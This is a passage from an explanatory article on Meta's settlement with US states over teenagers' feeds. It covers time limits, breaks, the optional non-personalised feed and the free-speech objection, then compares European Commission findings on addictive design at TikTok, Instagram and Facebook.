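The settlement leaves Meta's default ranking in place, so teenagers who want the non-personalised feed have to choose it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that the option covers only the home feed. She expects few teenagers to use it, because people rarely change default settings and tend to dislike chronological feeds. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since 24% of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already switched to a chronological feed. But those who do switch may not gain much, because experiments with chronological feeds have had mixed results.

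Infinite scroll also stays, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix. Adults' feeds don't change. California's list of the main terms includes no restriction on the number of ads that teenagers see or on how Meta chooses them. The time limits will affect advertising indirectly, because a teenager who goes from three hours a day to two gives Meta a third less time to show ads.

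The money is unlikely to change Meta's incentives much either. If Meta paid the full $17.1 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about 0.9% of its 2025 revenue each year. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts that revenue at $201 billion.

The contingent payments make more sense in light of the quitting experiments, in which adults who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. Teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram may similarly move to TikTok, so Meta would lose their attention and they wouldn't get a break. If every platform had the same limits, Meta would lose less to its competitors. It would pay about $5 billion more in that case, or roughly 0.25% of its annual revenue if spread over ten years. The states therefore have $5 billion to gain from getting TikTok, YouTube and Snap to agree to them.

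Shared limits could also help with the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, in which people stay on an app mainly because everyone else is on it. A 14-year-old who has to stop using the app at midnight misses less if their friends have to stop too.

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed breaks as a way to find out whether people are scrolling by choice, and the pauses could provide that evidence. Suppose 2% of teenagers normally close Instagram in the sixteenth minute, but 20% close it when the pause appears. Many of them would probably have been scrolling for longer than they wanted to, although some may have closed it because the interruption annoyed them. Meta and the auditor will be able to see the real figures, but the public probably won't. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, expects that the states will have to keep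 the audit reports confidential.

### Meta's defence and the free-speech objection

Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It presented the settlement as an extension of Teen Accounts, a set of automatic protections it introduced in 2024, and said the new rules would work only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. A company can have good reasons to settle a case it thinks it would win. Meta faced weeks of testimony about its internal documents, and Holly Grosshans of the campaign group Common Sense Media called the settlement a business decision to avoid that testimony. The settlement leaves the states' argument about causation untested and does not end the claims of individuals and school districts.

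Some critics argue that the state attorneys general went too far by using a settlement to get design changes that the First Amendment's free speech protections would have stopped a court or legislature from imposing. Kate Ruane, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jackson that the First Amendment question is largely closed for this settlement because Meta agreed to it. It isn't clear that anyone else could challenge the terms, even a teenager who loses access to something they wanted to read. Ruane also worries that age checks will mean collecting more data on everyone, and that a duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. Massachusetts says that users won't have to submit government identification.

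In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. It expressly left open whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that describes its ranking as a neutral reflection of what people click on may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that says it is making editorial choices. Real feeds use both content standards and user behaviour. States that have passed laws on feed design have had mixed results in court so far.

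### The trial that ended before it began

Jury selection in the second Los Angeles test case, which could have produced another verdict on design, began on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. They blamed features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two people have exchanged messages on Snapchat.

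Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October for an undisclosed amount. Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the case ended during jury selection, so no jury heard the evidence. Settlements like these compensate some plaintiffs sooner but keep documents and expert testimony out of open court.

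### Europe's cases on addictive design

The European Commission has gone further than the American states in challenging how feeds work, but it has not yet made any company change its feed. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can therefore find that a company broke the law by ignoring a serious risk, without proving that the average user is worse off.

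The European Commission has issued three preliminary findings on feed design in 2026, separate from its December finding on scam ads. The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, describes the Commission's concern that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive "system 1" in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

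On 10 July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook. In its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it said Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and that teenagers can easily dismiss its time-management tools. The American settlement seven weeks later addressed the second complaint by giving parents control of the limits, but it differs from the Commission's findings on other points.

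| Feature | American settlement, for under-18s | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Optional non-personalised home feed | A recommender less oriented to engagement |
| Infinite scroll | No change | Off by default |
| Autoplay | Off by default | Off by default |
| Breaks | Pauses at 15, 60 and 90 minutes | Effective screen-time breaks |

European users already have something like the settlement's optional feed, because since 2023 the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The European Commission still thinks the default feeds are a problem.

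The finding of 6 November, on TikTok's main "For You" feed, is the most specific about ranking. The Commission says the feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including some about weight loss or mental health struggles, and that a "not interested" button has done little to prevent this. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. TikTok said the findings were inaccurate and distorted how its platform works.

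Dropping viewing time as a signal would be a large change with uncertain effects. TikTok plays one video after another, so it learns something from how long a person watches each one, but most people press "like" or "not interested" on only a few. Other signals have drawbacks too, as YouTube found with clicks and X with replies. If TikTok relied more on likes and comments, creators might post more videos designed to provoke them. Survey answers would be a better replacement, if TikTok could collect enough of them.

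All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue. A court may eventually have to decide whether the law allows the Commission to prescribe such detailed changes. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable and says the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.
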